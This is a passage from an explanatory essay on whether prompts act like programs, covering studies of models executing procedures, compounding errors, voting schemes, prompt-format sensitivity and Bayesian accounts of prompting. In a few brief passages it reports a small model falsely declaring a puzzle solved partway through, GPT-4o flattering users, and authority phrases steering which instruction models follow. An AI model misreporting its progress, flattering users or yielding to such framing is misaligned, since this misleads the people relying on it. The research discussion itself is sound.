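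A network also doesn't have to behave well on the prompts that make it universal. A version of Γ that flips every bit of every answer would still be universal, because for each function, the prompt that computes the opposite answer would yield the right result. Universality guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, even if that prompt has to compensate for what the network itself adds. The strong reading needs a different guarantee, that the prompt a person actually writes will have the effect its words prescribe, with nothing added.

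Schuurmans and colleagues showed that one system prompt makes Gemini respond correctly to 2,027 pairs of symbols. A user who asks the same model for advice about a divorce supplies no table of rules, so most of the answer has to come from the weights.

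## How faithfully models carry out a procedure they are given

In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave asked it to act as a Linux terminal and reply to his commands only with what the screen would show. Willison (2022), a software developer, linked to the experiment on his blog and called the results "surprisingly realistic". Degrave could create a file, put jokes in it and read them back later, although ChatGPT had no Linux system to run the commands on and produced its replies using only its weights and the text so far.

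To get some of the replies right, ChatGPT had to combine the effects of several commands. Another user who tried the same game that week saved a short C program that prints "ho ho", ran a command that changes every h to a g, then compiled and ran the altered program. ChatGPT correctly printed "go go".

Other replies were merely plausible. When Degrave ran a very inefficient program that finds the first ten prime numbers, ChatGPT gave the right answer in about 10 seconds, while his laptop took 30. ChatGPT almost certainly wrote out a familiar list without doing the computation. The terminal also appeared to have an internet connection. Degrave used it to send questions to a version of ChatGPT, and Willison described the answers as hallucinated. The other user asked for the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain the digit 1. ChatGPT printed 11, 17 and 21 and left out eight others.

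A model's output looks the same whether the model computed it or made it up, so a test of faithful execution needs tasks with known answers. The test also has to give the model the plan, because otherwise the model may fail a long task by never working out what to do.

### Textbook algorithms in English

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, rewrote 30 algorithms from a standard computer science textbook as numbered English instructions, with loops written as sentences such as "go back to Step 1". The prompts told the model to print the current values as it went and included the first line of the computation, so that the model would continue it rather than rephrase the instructions. They tested each algorithm on ten random inputs, mostly lists of nine or ten items, or about half as many for the more complex algorithms.

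GPT-4 got all 260 answers right on 26 of the algorithms, which cover sorting, searching and finding routes through networks. The two older GPT-3.5 models averaged about 35 per cent. Every model scored zero on the other four algorithms, which need long decimal calculations. GPT-4 still followed the steps in order, but when a calculation was too hard, it wrote down a wrong number and continued as if it were correct.

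Zheng and colleagues then replaced the English instructions with Python code for the same algorithms, and GPT-4's average on the 26 fell from 100 to 65.4 per cent. It still managed every binary search, but it failed every test of a standard shortest-path algorithm. An interpreter should do better with Python, which has exact rules, than with English, which does not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the code did not lead the model to work step by step, so it skipped to an answer. GPT-4 reliably kept track of variables such as `total` only when the prompt made it write their values down, whereas CPython does so without being asked. Its faithfulness therefore depended partly on the skill of the people who wrote the prompts.

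### How small errors add up

A perfect score on short procedures is weak evidence that a model can carry out long ones. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, that probability is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

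Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task that a model completes with a given chance of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and at 99.9 per cent the length rises to 693. For small error rates, halving the rate doubles the length, so an improvement too small to notice on a short test can matter a great deal on a long task. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model needs an error rate of no more than ln(2)/1,000,000, or about 7 in ten million. GPT-4's perfect score is based on far too few steps to establish such a rate, since its 260 answers would total only 26,000 lines even if each had taken 100.

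The formula assumes a constant error rate, but real models often become less accurate as a task goes on.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as evidence against the reasoning abilities of language models. The paper tested reasoning models, which post-training has taught to write out a long stretch of working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules.

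One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

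The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, handled Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks well, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. When Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive algorithm to the prompt in pseudocode, accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same point. They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out a solution as well as finding one.

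Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He mainly objected that the test measured how much the models could or would write. At ten tokens per move, the models reach their 64,000-token limit at 12 or 13 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit. He argued that the models stop early by choice, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

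Stopping early would explain a short list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of the list. In the runs without the algorithm, Shojaee and colleagues recorded the first error in each solution. It typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 with ten. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. This would be odd if the model were following the recursive procedure, because the first 1,023 moves of the twelve-disk solution are exactly the ten-disk solution.

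Lawsen also asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. The result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could execute it themselves, since Lua would run the function.

The wording of Apple's prompt is a more serious weakness. The pseudocode is followed by the sentence "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad to help you solve the problem", which allows a model to ignore the algorithm and use its own method. The recursive form is also awkward to follow by hand, because the solver has to track which nested call it is in. In a second puzzle, which involves swapping coloured checkers, the supplied algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so it did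 not prescribe a sequence of steps. The experiment shows that giving these models an algorithm did not help them, but it is weaker evidence that they fail at a procedure they are trying to follow.

When a model makes a mistake, it may give no sign of it. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model without reasoning training, which was given the rules but not the algorithm. Its first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 and many later moves were illegal. At move 63 of the 127 required, the model wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg. Python, by contrast, stops and reports the line where the error occurred if a program tries to take an item from an empty list.

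### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to 7.

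All but the smallest of the models tested almost always got the first turn right. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes could not lower the score directly. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier replies with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which must be an effect of length. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models,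 such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, showed almost no effect of length but still made more mistakes after a history full of mistakes.

Given how language models are pretrained, we would expect them to make more arithmetic errors when their context already contains some, since a transcript full of bad sums is likely to continue with more. If `total` holds the wrong value in a Python program, the program will carry that error forward, but the interpreter will still add as accurately as before.

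Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Training that rewards right answers may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. It may also help that these models reason afresh at each turn and, judging by what they write, do not look back at their earlier answers. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their work only partly fixed the problem.

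In a final test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into one turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six words. The table gives the results for four leading reasoning models of 2025. The last column uses the formula above to convert each length into an error rate, assuming that the models added the numbers one by one.

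| Model | Longest list | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The conversion is rough because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a model can add a long list in parts and then combine the results. That makes a list of 2,176 numbers easier than a chain of 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before. Even at GPT-5's rate, the chance of completing a million steps would be practically zero.

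### A million steps without an error

Two months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a perfect solution of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model without reasoning training.

Each call to the model covered only one move of the solution. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. Ordinary software read the reply and put the new position into the next prompt. The strategy was also simpler to follow than Apple's recursive algorithm. In the usual version of such a rule, the smallest disk moves one peg along on every other turn, and the move in between is the only legal move of another disk, so there are no nested calls to keep track of.

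This arrangement removes the history, so self-conditioning cannot occur. The error rate per move stayed about the same however many disks there were. But it was still on the order of one in a thousand, which would mean about a thousand mistakes in the full run.

Voting dealt with those. For every move, the software collected several independent replies and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

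P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.999 and there is no voting, a flawless run through the whole puzzle is practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the chance of a flawless run to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues chose three, so the run needed more than three million calls.

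The formula assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, but some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, because the model tended to get stuck in loops of confused reasoning.

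Most of the reliability therefore came from outside the model. Researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and ordinary software ran the loop, carried the position forward, counted the votes and rejected bad replies. The model had to get a single move right far more often than not. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of systems in which several agents check one another, also attributes the reliability to splitting the task into steps and to the voting, and describes a task of this depth as "catastrophic" for a single agent. The work was divided similarly in the proof by Schuurmans and colleagues, where Gemini looked up rules and a loop did everything else.

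Voting works here only because it happens after every move. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, a reply that covers 1,000 moves is entirely correct 37 per cent of the time, and one that covers 10,000 moves is entirely correct about once in 22,000 attempts. A vote among replies that long would seldom include two correct ones. This may be why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority votes on answers that covered many steps.

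The voting scheme is more limited than the error correction in ordinary computers, which a defender of the interpreter comparison could cite as a parallel. Meyerson and colleagues note that stored and transmitted bits flip all the time, and that error correction lets programmers treat computing as exact. That correction serves every program that runs on the computer, and programmers don't have to think about it. The voting scheme needs someone to cut the task into small steps beforehand, and in this form it needs replies that match exactly. It would not work for a prompt that asks for a letter of condolence, because no two good replies are the same. The experiment does establish that a system built around a model can execute some procedures extremely faithfully.

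### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

The three-line price program prints 62 for an input of 52 every time. A language model may answer the same prompt differently from run to run, mainly because of sampling. Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to prevent this by making the model always choose the most probable token.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output often varies because of how computers add. They store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A company that serves a model to many people processes their requests in batches. The batch size can depend on how many people are using the service at that moment, and it can change the order in which the chips add up the numbers inside the network. If two tokens have almost equal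 scores, a difference in the last digit may decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token. In 2025, engineers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, identified varying batch size as the main source of variation at temperature zero. They also showed that the outputs become identical when the software keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size.

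Repeatable output isn't necessarily faithful, however. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, it failed completely at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and failed completely only at nine, so randomness evidently didn't cause the collapse. Meyerson and colleagues even relied on randomness to correct errors. They took the first vote on each move at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1, because further votes at temperature zero would have repeated any mistake in the first.

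### Newer models and real interpreters

Recent models still make mistakes when they follow procedures. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models step-by-step arithmetic in which each line adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. The models ranged in size from 1.5 billion weights to 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5). On average, they got 63 per cent of 5-step procedures right and 20 per cent of 95-step procedures. The accuracy of six models, including Kimi K2.5, fell by more than 55 percentage points between those lengths. Allowing steps to refer to values from up to seven lines back lowered the average by a further 24 points.

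These averages don't fit a constant error rate per step, which would take accuracy from 63 per cent at 5 steps to about 0.02 per cent at 95. The averages combine strong models with two that did badly at every length. The models also did more than make errors in single lines. Some gave no answer, some answered before reaching the end, and some wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. They rarely corrected a wrong first answer.

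The benchmark also demands precise arithmetic. It requires agreement to three decimal places and keeps procedures that lead to infinite values or division by zero, so some failures probably resemble GPT-4's on the decimal algorithms. Panda and colleagues think arithmetic errors alone may not explain the decline, but they do not claim to have established the cause. The models they tested all have open weights, and none is among the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

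Failures have become less common, at least among the strongest models. In the word-adding task, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few steps when it answered directly, its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The three models were released within about eight months of each other. The task is artificial, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the error rate of the best current models could be much lower, though the evidence gives no reason to think it has reached zero.

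Developers have largely stopped depending on language models to carry out exact procedures themselves. The blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* examines the machine on which ChatGPT's later code interpreter runs programs. It is a real Linux system with a Python server among its running processes, and it contains a file with a message telling users that they have their own sandboxed system. It can read a list of files from a disk, whereas the model had to make one up for Degrave's terminal. A developer's forum post from March 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers*, similarly describes coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw as language models surrounded by external tools that run the code they write.

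A model that writes code for a Python interpreter to run is doing what Haldar called compiling. For the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, the model can then write a short function instead of listing 32,767 moves without an error.

Handing steps to code works for the parts of a prompt that someone can express as code. Sinha and colleagues note that reasoning is often too fuzzy for that, and that a model needs to execute steps reliably even to call the right tools. If a shop's system prompt says to refund customers who have a good reason, Python can issue the refund, but the model still has to decide whether the reason is good.

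## Prompts are written in a language with no definition

Suppose the shop replaces "a good reason" with an explicit rule: "Refund items that are unopened or less than 30 days old and have a receipt." A customer brings back a kettle, still sealed, that she bought 60 days ago, and she has no receipt. In Python, the condition would be

```
unopened or age < 30 and receipt
```

and she would get her money. Python's reference manual puts `and` before `or`, just as it puts division before addition, so the line means "unopened, or else both recent and with a receipt". If an interpreter printed `False` for the kettle, any programmer could cite that rule and report a bug. A language definition makes "the interpreter is wrong" a statement that people can check.

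No document defines what the English sentence means. Most shops insist on a receipt, so many readers would apply the last condition to every refund and turn the customer away. If one model refunds the kettle and another refuses, nobody can show that either has misread the rule. The shop's owner can explain what she meant, but another owner could write the same words and mean the opposite. A third model would only add another reading. Because the only test of what the prompt means is what some model does with it, no model can fail that test.

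The sentence does have a meaning. Everyone would agree that a model had misread it if it refunded only opened, year-old items. English has shared meanings that cover most of what people write in prompts, but it has no way to settle the cases where competent readers disagree. The owner can add "Every refund needs a receipt", which settles the case of the kettle but leaves open whether a photograph of a receipt counts.

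### Could the model be its own definition?

The blogger csmeyer, in *English Isn't a Programming Language*, describes a programming language as syntax plus semantics and argues that English doesn't qualify because the same prompt can yield different code each time. Software companies therefore save the generated code instead of the prompt. The more basic problem is that there is no definition to check a model's reply against, even if the model gives the same reply on every run.

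A defender of the comparison could answer that the model itself is the definition, as the interpreter has been for some programming languages. Perl 5 had no written standard, so programmers treated the behaviour of its interpreter as the rule. But they could read the interpreter's source code, and its maintainers tried not to break old programs. A model's weights contain no rules that readers can consult. If the weights are the definition, the model can never misread a prompt, and the meaning of any prompt may change when the company releases a new model.

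Written standards have gaps too. The 1989 C standard left open whether −52 divided by 5 gives −10 or −11. Compiler makers could choose either, provided they documented the choice, until the 1999 revision settled on −10. The standard imposes no requirements at all on programs with what it calls undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest value an ordinary signed integer can hold. On most processors the sum wraps round to a large negative number, which would make the test `x + 1 > x` false. But a compiler may treat this overflow as impossible and replace the test with "true". The same program can then give different answers at different optimisation settings without the compiler having a bug.

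The C programmer is better off here than the shop's owner, because the standard states what it leaves open and lists the known cases in an annex, and programmers have tools that detect many of them. Nobody could draw up such a list for prompts. Authors usually discover that an instruction was ambiguous when a model interprets it in a way they hadn't considered.

### Dijkstra's case against natural-language programming

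The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument for formal languages in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He argued that communicating across an interface is itself work, so a badly chosen interface can increase the work for both the person and the machine. Since the early days of computing, people had complained that machines carry out even instructions with obvious mistakes. Some proposed machines that would take instructions in Dutch or English, on the assumption that people would have less to do if the machine did more.

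Formal languages reduce that problem, in his view, because their few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. High-level programming languages had already made many silly mistakes produce error messages, where earlier machines would have printed a wrong answer. Natural language has no such check, and its "naturalness", he wrote, amounts to the ease with which people can make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He supported this with a sweeping history of mathematics, which on his account stagnated while it relied on words and advanced once Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz gave it symbols. He thought people should regard symbols as a privilege rather than a burden, because they let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

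In an earlier note, Dijkstra argues that a reviewer who understands the problem but not programming will be misled by familiar words and will probably be satisfied on recognising the problem. The refund rule would easily pass such a review.

Marcus made a similar case after ChatGPT appeared. He quotes the software entrepreneur Phil Libin, who said that engineers use formal languages because these make it "much, much easier to specify what you want". Marcus, who had programmed since he was eight, adds that when a program failed, he knew that the mistake was his and that fixing it would fix the program. He calls this a social contract between programmer and machine. He fears that debugging with language models also means dealing with machines that may not follow their instructions. His example is a text that was allegedly ChatGPT's system prompt. ChatGPT's output had plainly violated the directives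 in it.

Marcus's complaint is partly about faithful execution, but the lack of a language definition makes the problem worse. If the owner and the model read the refund rule differently, she can't tell without defined terms whether the model broke the contract or she drafted it badly, so she doesn't know whether to correct the model or the wording.

Dijkstra ended with a hunch that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Companies have since made them, and hundreds of millions of people use them without much difficulty, which counts against the hunch. But his argument about specification still holds, because it concerns how much the author's text specifies, regardless of how capable the machine is.

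### The case for letting the reader infer

Hospitals, armies and shops run on instructions in ordinary language, and this mostly works because people fill the gaps from context. Strict programming languages leave no room for this. If a programmer types `retrun total`, Python stops with a syntax error, although anyone can see what the programmer meant. A language model can interpret the line despite the typo, as the people Dijkstra was arguing with had hoped machines would. The OpenClaw installer depends on the same ability.

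Madaan's April 2023 tutorial, *LLMs Are Stochastic Compilers*, presents prompting as the next step in a progression. Programmers moved from machine code to assembly language and then to C and Python, each time stating the same task in less detail, and now they can state it in English. Madaan calls the analogy imprecise, and it is weakest at this last step. People can check whether a compiler has translated a C or Python program correctly because those languages have definitions. English has none, so they can judge a translation from it only by their own sense of what the prompt's author wanted.

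An interpreter that guesses can also guess wrong. In the 1960s and 1970s, Warren Teitelman developed DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a system that corrected programmers' apparent errors. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, a colleague at Xerox once typed a command to delete his backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign. He had none, so DWIM interpreted the command as one to delete everything and began to do so. A strict interpreter would have reported that it found no such files.

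People who depend on English can also repair misunderstandings. They ask what the speaker meant, and when a lot of money depends on the wording, they define their terms in a contract and let a court decide disputes. A model can ask too, but in an automated system there may be nobody to answer. Prompts have no equivalent of a court, whose rulings bind later readers of the same words.

### How format and framing change the result

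Python's manual specifies which differences in a program's text matter. Extra spaces around a plus sign change nothing, while extra spaces at the start of a line can change what the program does. Prompts have no such manual, so researchers have had to find out by experiment which differences matter.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a prompt, which differ only in details such as capitalization, the punctuation after a label like "Answer", and the spacing between fields. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Layouts that worked well for one model often did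 not work well for another.

Newer models have shown similar effects. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" and 33.0 per cent with a question mark, though the latter was an extreme case, as the average over all 30 characters was 69.3 per cent. Specifying the separator in the prompt in effect defines a small part of the prompt's language. Doing so improved scores, by 14.2 points for one small Qwen model.

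Part of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers or look for exact wording, and so mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. For Gemma-2 on one science test, the standard deviation across 12 prompt templates was 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 when another model judged the answers. Human annotators also checked 50 questions from each of six tests, and for 73 per cent of the questions they found the answers all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. Conventional scoring therefore exaggerated the sensitivity, though the template still affected whether the model answered correctly on the remaining 27 per cent.

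Reasoning models can be very stable when the system prompt changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no system prompt, with one that described an expert and prescribed a method, and with one that demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 per cent, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference between conditions. But each question has one correct answer among five printed options, so the surrounding text has very little to specify.

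Errors in the question itself do more damage. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed questions from six multiple-choice tests in ways that left the correct answer the same. For each type of change they recorded the largest drop in accuracy:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
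| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The averages were 2.6 and 5.1 points, far below the extremes of 2023, but a single type of change still altered the models' ranking in 63 per cent of cases. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the variation may be chance. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help with typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found, on a sample of only 100, that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points in thinking mode, more than in standard mode. A model may simply return a worse answer when a prompt contains a typo, whereas Python rejects many typos outright.

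All of these tests have known answers, so they measure how form affects accuracy, but not how a model interprets an instruction. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring interpretation. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of harmless but incompatible directives, such as arguing that remote work raises productivity and arguing that it lowers productivity, each without mentioning the other side. They put both directives in one message and placed one of 400 short phrases before the second. The phrases averaged eight words and did not alter the task, for example "This request has executive sponsorship."

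When no phrase introduced either directive, the five open models tried to satisfy both in 75 to 97 per cent of cases. When a phrase introduced one of them, the models followed only that directive in 27 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This rose to 74 to 85 per cent with the ten most effective phrases, which appealed to past favours, claimed authority or ordered the model to drop everything else. With the ten least effective, it stayed below 11 per cent. The temperature was zero, so sampling does not explain the differences. Nonsense Latin in the same place also changed the results, but meaningful phrases had a consistently larger effect.

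A human assistant would also take more notice of a request with executive sponsorship, and Geng and colleagues say that the models' response need not be a flaw. It may reflect conventions the models learned from human writing. The models largely agreed on which kinds of phrase work best, which suggests that prompts have something like common rules. But Geng and colleagues had to discover those rules by experiment, and nobody has promised to keep them the same in the next model.

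### Adding a defined language around the prompt

Dijkstra guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, computer science would consist mainly of working towards a well-defined formal system. Some recent software does roughly that by surrounding English with a formal layer with exact rules and letting the model handle the rest.

LMQL, a query language that Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev presented in 2023, constrains a model's output. The programmer writes a prompt with named gaps and states, for instance, that the gap `VERDICT` may contain only "refund" or "refuse". As the model generates text, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the constraint and rescales the others. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the constraint excludes the first, the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The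 constraint has an exact meaning, and the model cannot answer "it depends". But LMQL has no rule for deciding the kettle case, so the model still has to choose between the two permitted words.

CoRE, which Xu, Li and colleagues described in 2024, explicitly treats the model as an interpreter. Each step of a program has a name, a type, an instruction in English and a connection to the steps that may follow. An ordinary step leads to one successor, a decision step can branch, and a terminal step ends the program. These rules determine which routes through the program are possible. The model carries out the English instructions and judges which branch applies, so the program doesn't define the answer to a question such as "Is the item eligible?"

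In DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, a programmer declares a task's inputs and outputs, for example `purchase_date, condition, receipt -> refund`, and DSPy builds the prompt. Ordinary Python code controls when the program calls the model and what it does with the output. The declaration fixes the fields and, if the programmer specifies them, their types, but the model has to infer what `refund` means from the name. Renaming an output therefore changes the prompt and may change the result, whereas renaming a variable throughout a Python program doesn't change what the program does.

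DSPy can also search for the wording or worked examples that score best on a set of test cases, by a measure that the programmer supplies. That measure comes closest to a definition because it provides a way to check whether an answer is wrong, though it covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes Nightjar, a system in which a prompt sits inside a Python program and works directly on its variables. In the main example, a loop reads a user's queries about a network of research papers. The prompt tells the model to update the network, save a reply under `response`, and leave the loop if the query indicates that the user has finished. The model does this by issuing requests ("effects") that ordinary software ("handlers") carries out. In the formal version, `Lookup` fetches a variable's value,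 `Assign` stores one, and `Goto` jumps to a labelled point in the program.

Each effect has an exact definition. The prompt marks the variables that the model may read or write, and the handler returns an error if the model tries to look up any other. The handler also won't let the prompt finish until every variable marked for writing has a value. A programmer can therefore rely on `response` existing at that point, but its contents may be false. The definition of `Goto` covers what happens once the model decides to leave the loop, but not how to decide whether a user who types "That's all for paper 14" is ending the session or only the topic.

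Cheng and colleagues tested Nightjar on 25 programs of their own against versions that pass data to the model and back by hand. Average length fell from 42.0 lines to 25.1, a reduction they put at 39.6 per cent. The pass rate, averaged over five runs, rose from 78 to 85 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 74 to 78 per cent with GPT-4.1, while the running time roughly tripled or quadrupled. (Their headline gain of up to 19 points comes from a comparison with hand-written versions that also had a code interpreter, which did worse than the plain ones.)

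A version restricted to the formal effects passed only 60 and 61 per cent, mainly because it could not handle some Python-specific features. The better version lets the model evaluate Python expressions and run whole blocks of code, and Cheng and colleagues concede that its safeguards are incomplete. The wider interface performed better in this experiment, although the narrow one that Dijkstra favoured was easier to define.

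### Behaviour documents as partial definitions

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should read instructions. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Both cover how a model should weigh instructions from different people, and both work through particular cases, so to that extent they serve as definitions. For example, the Model Spec includes a rule against sycophancy. When an update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, critics could cite that rule, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

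But a language standard binds every implementation of the language, and compiler makers can run test suites to check that they conform. Each behaviour document covers only one company's models, so the same prompt comes under different rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. The documents describe what training aims for, and neither company claims its models always conform. Most of the rules also use terms that need interpretation. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow an unusual instruction from a business if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. Careful readers can disagree about what is plausible, but not about whether `and` takes precedence over `or` in a programming language.

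The constitution gives the example of an ambiguous system prompt that tells the model to respond only in formal English, followed by a user who writes in French. The business may have wanted English regardless of the user's language, or it may have cared only about formality and forgotten that some customers speak other languages. If the rest of the prompt doesn't make this clear, the constitution suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages. That is a sensible compromise, but the constitution only says "might", so a reply in English alone would not break the rule.

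Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret unclear passages of the constitution in the way that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the company's explanations and wider intentions. The makers of a C compiler interpret the C standard beforehand, so the compiler doesn't have to do so while compiling a program, and other people can check their work against the same text. Claude has to interpret both the shop's refund rule and the document that explains how to interpret that rule.

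## How prior knowledge changes what a prompt does

The refund rule doesn't settle the case of the sealed kettle, but a model asked to decide it will still give an answer. If most of the shops in its training text insisted on receipts, it will probably refuse the refund. A model's prior is what its weights make likely before the prompt gives it any information on the matter. Few people would object to the prior filling gaps like this one, but it also affects the model's answers when the prompt is perfectly clear.

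This suggests a rival to the interpreter view, in which a prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, and the model continues it in whatever way its training makes likely given that evidence. On this view, an instruction in a prompt is usually strong evidence, but it is not a command in the way a line of Python is.

### Prediction as an average over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this view a mathematical form. They supposed that behind every training document lies a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs what tends to follow what. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. If t stands for a possible task, the prediction is

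P(output | prompt) = Σₜ P(output | t, prompt) · P(t | prompt)

Each term is the prediction the model would make if it were certain of task t, weighted by the probability of t in the light of the prompt. That weight is the posterior probability of the task. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(prompt | t) · P(t), where P(t) is the prior. (Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, because there may be a continuum of concepts.)

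One prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies give both nationalities and occupations after a name, but the two completed statements indicate that a nationality comes next, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with labels, and the task can only be ordinary labelling or reversed labelling, in which favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Reversed labelling is rare, so the prior odds against it are 99 to 1. The labels are also noisy, so under either rule a review gets the expected label only 80 per cent of the time. A favourable review marked "negative" is then four times as likely under the reversed rule as under the ordinary one. Each demonstration with a reversed label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed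 rule by four, and after n of them those odds are 4ⁿ to 99.

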